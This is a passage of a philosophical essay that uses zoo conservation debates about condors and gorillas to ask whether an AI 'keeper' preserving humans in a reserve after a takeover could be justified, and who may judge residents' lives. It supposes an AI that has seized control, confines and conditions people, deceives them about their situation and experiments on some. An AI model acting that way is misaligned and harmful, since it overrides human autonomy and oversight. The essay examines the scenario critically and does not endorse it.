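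The condors also had keepers who wanted to return them to the wild. The environmental philosopher Robert Loftin argued that a species is better off captive than extinct, because conditions might improve and captivity keeps some future options open. Chris Draper of the Born Free Foundation, an animal welfare charity, replied that capturing the last animals makes sense only if the aim is to release them as quickly as possible, and that capture has little point unless someone also restores their habitat. An AI keeper could meet Loftin's standard just by keeping humans alive, but it would meet Draper's only if it planned to release them.

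Even Loftin's hope depends on the keeper being willing to continue. Braverman describes a plan, in force since 2012, in which the American zoo association sorts its breeding programmes by how sustainable they are. Zoos are to phase out programmes with fewer than 50 animals, although many of the species in them are also endangered in the wild. There were 240 such programmes in 2011.

### Gorillas and the Gorilla

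Jamieson asks whether confining a few mountain gorillas in a zoo is better than letting the species die out. Most environmentalists think it obviously is. Jamieson suspects them of sacrificing "the lower-case gorilla for the upper-case Gorilla", and of treating animals as vehicles for their genes. According to notes on his *Zoos Revisited*, he thinks we can't have duties to a species because a species, unlike the individual animals in it, has no inner life and no welfare that anyone could improve. In *Eight reasons why zoos are good for conservation*, however, the conservationist James Borrell answers "One hundred times, yes" when asked whether he would rather have a species in captivity than not at all.

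Jamieson's complaint holds only if captivity is bad for the gorillas. If they lived well in the zoo, nobody would be sacrificing them. Residents with good lives are likewise not victims of a wish to preserve humanity, even if that wish is the only reason they exist. The experimental subjects would be victims of it, and the survival of *Homo sapiens* would not excuse what happened to them.

But humans, presumably unlike gorillas, have views about the future of their own kind. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026) reports surveys in which about two-thirds of participants in the United States and China said that human extinction in the next century would be bad, and fewer than one in ten said it would be good. Their main reasons included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations. People also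 go to great trouble to keep a language or a religion alive, and we usually think they do this because they care about it, not that they are sacrificing themselves to an abstraction. If the residents cared about humanity's survival in this way, continuing it could make their own lives better.

This is a good reply to Jamieson, but it doesn't justify every reserve. Someone who fears the loss of human progress may get little comfort from a reserve that preserves human bodies but falsifies human history. The environmentalist David Brower said that a condor is only 5% bone and feathers and that the rest is place. One could similarly think that much of what is worth preserving in humanity is what people do together, and that a reserve which stopped them from doing it would fail to preserve much of what matters. Caring about humanity's survival also doesn't give anyone the right to make others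 suffer for it. A man may accept a hard life to keep his people going, but he can't make that choice for a child in the keeper's laboratory.

### Who may judge

People alive before the takeover know what free life was like, so they can see what the reserve lacks. But their horror at the idea may show only that the reserve is worse than what they had, and it could still be much better than extinction. They can refuse to live there themselves, but they wouldn't be the ones living there in 500 years.

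People born into this life know it at first hand, so an outsider needs a very good reason to insist that a resident who says she is glad to be alive would be better off never having existed. But Kavka's slave is also glad to be alive, and that doesn't excuse the people who sold and bought him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes the puzzle that creating someone whose life is flawed but worth having seems to harm nobody, since she would otherwise not exist, yet in some cases still seems wrong.

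Her testimony is also reliable only to the extent that she is free to answer differently. In the conditioned reserve, the keeper taught her what to say, and in the hidden reserve, she doesn't know what the question is about. The people with the most reason to answer no may be underground, where nobody asks them. When neither generation's answer is reliable, an observer has to judge by how the residents live, using a theory of what makes a life good that may be mistaken.

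People born in the reserve have the better claim to judge whether their own lives are worth living, provided they know the facts and can speak freely, while people who lived before it can judge whether it continues anything they cared about. Neither group can consent to suffering on the other's behalf.

The residents' decisions about children would be better evidence than their words. If they knew about the keeper, could refuse to have children without punishment, and still had them generation after generation, the people best placed to judge life in the reserve would have made a considered judgement that it was worth passing on. This wouldn't prove them right, since people have children for many reasons. A keeper that needed a next generation would also have a reason not to let them refuse.
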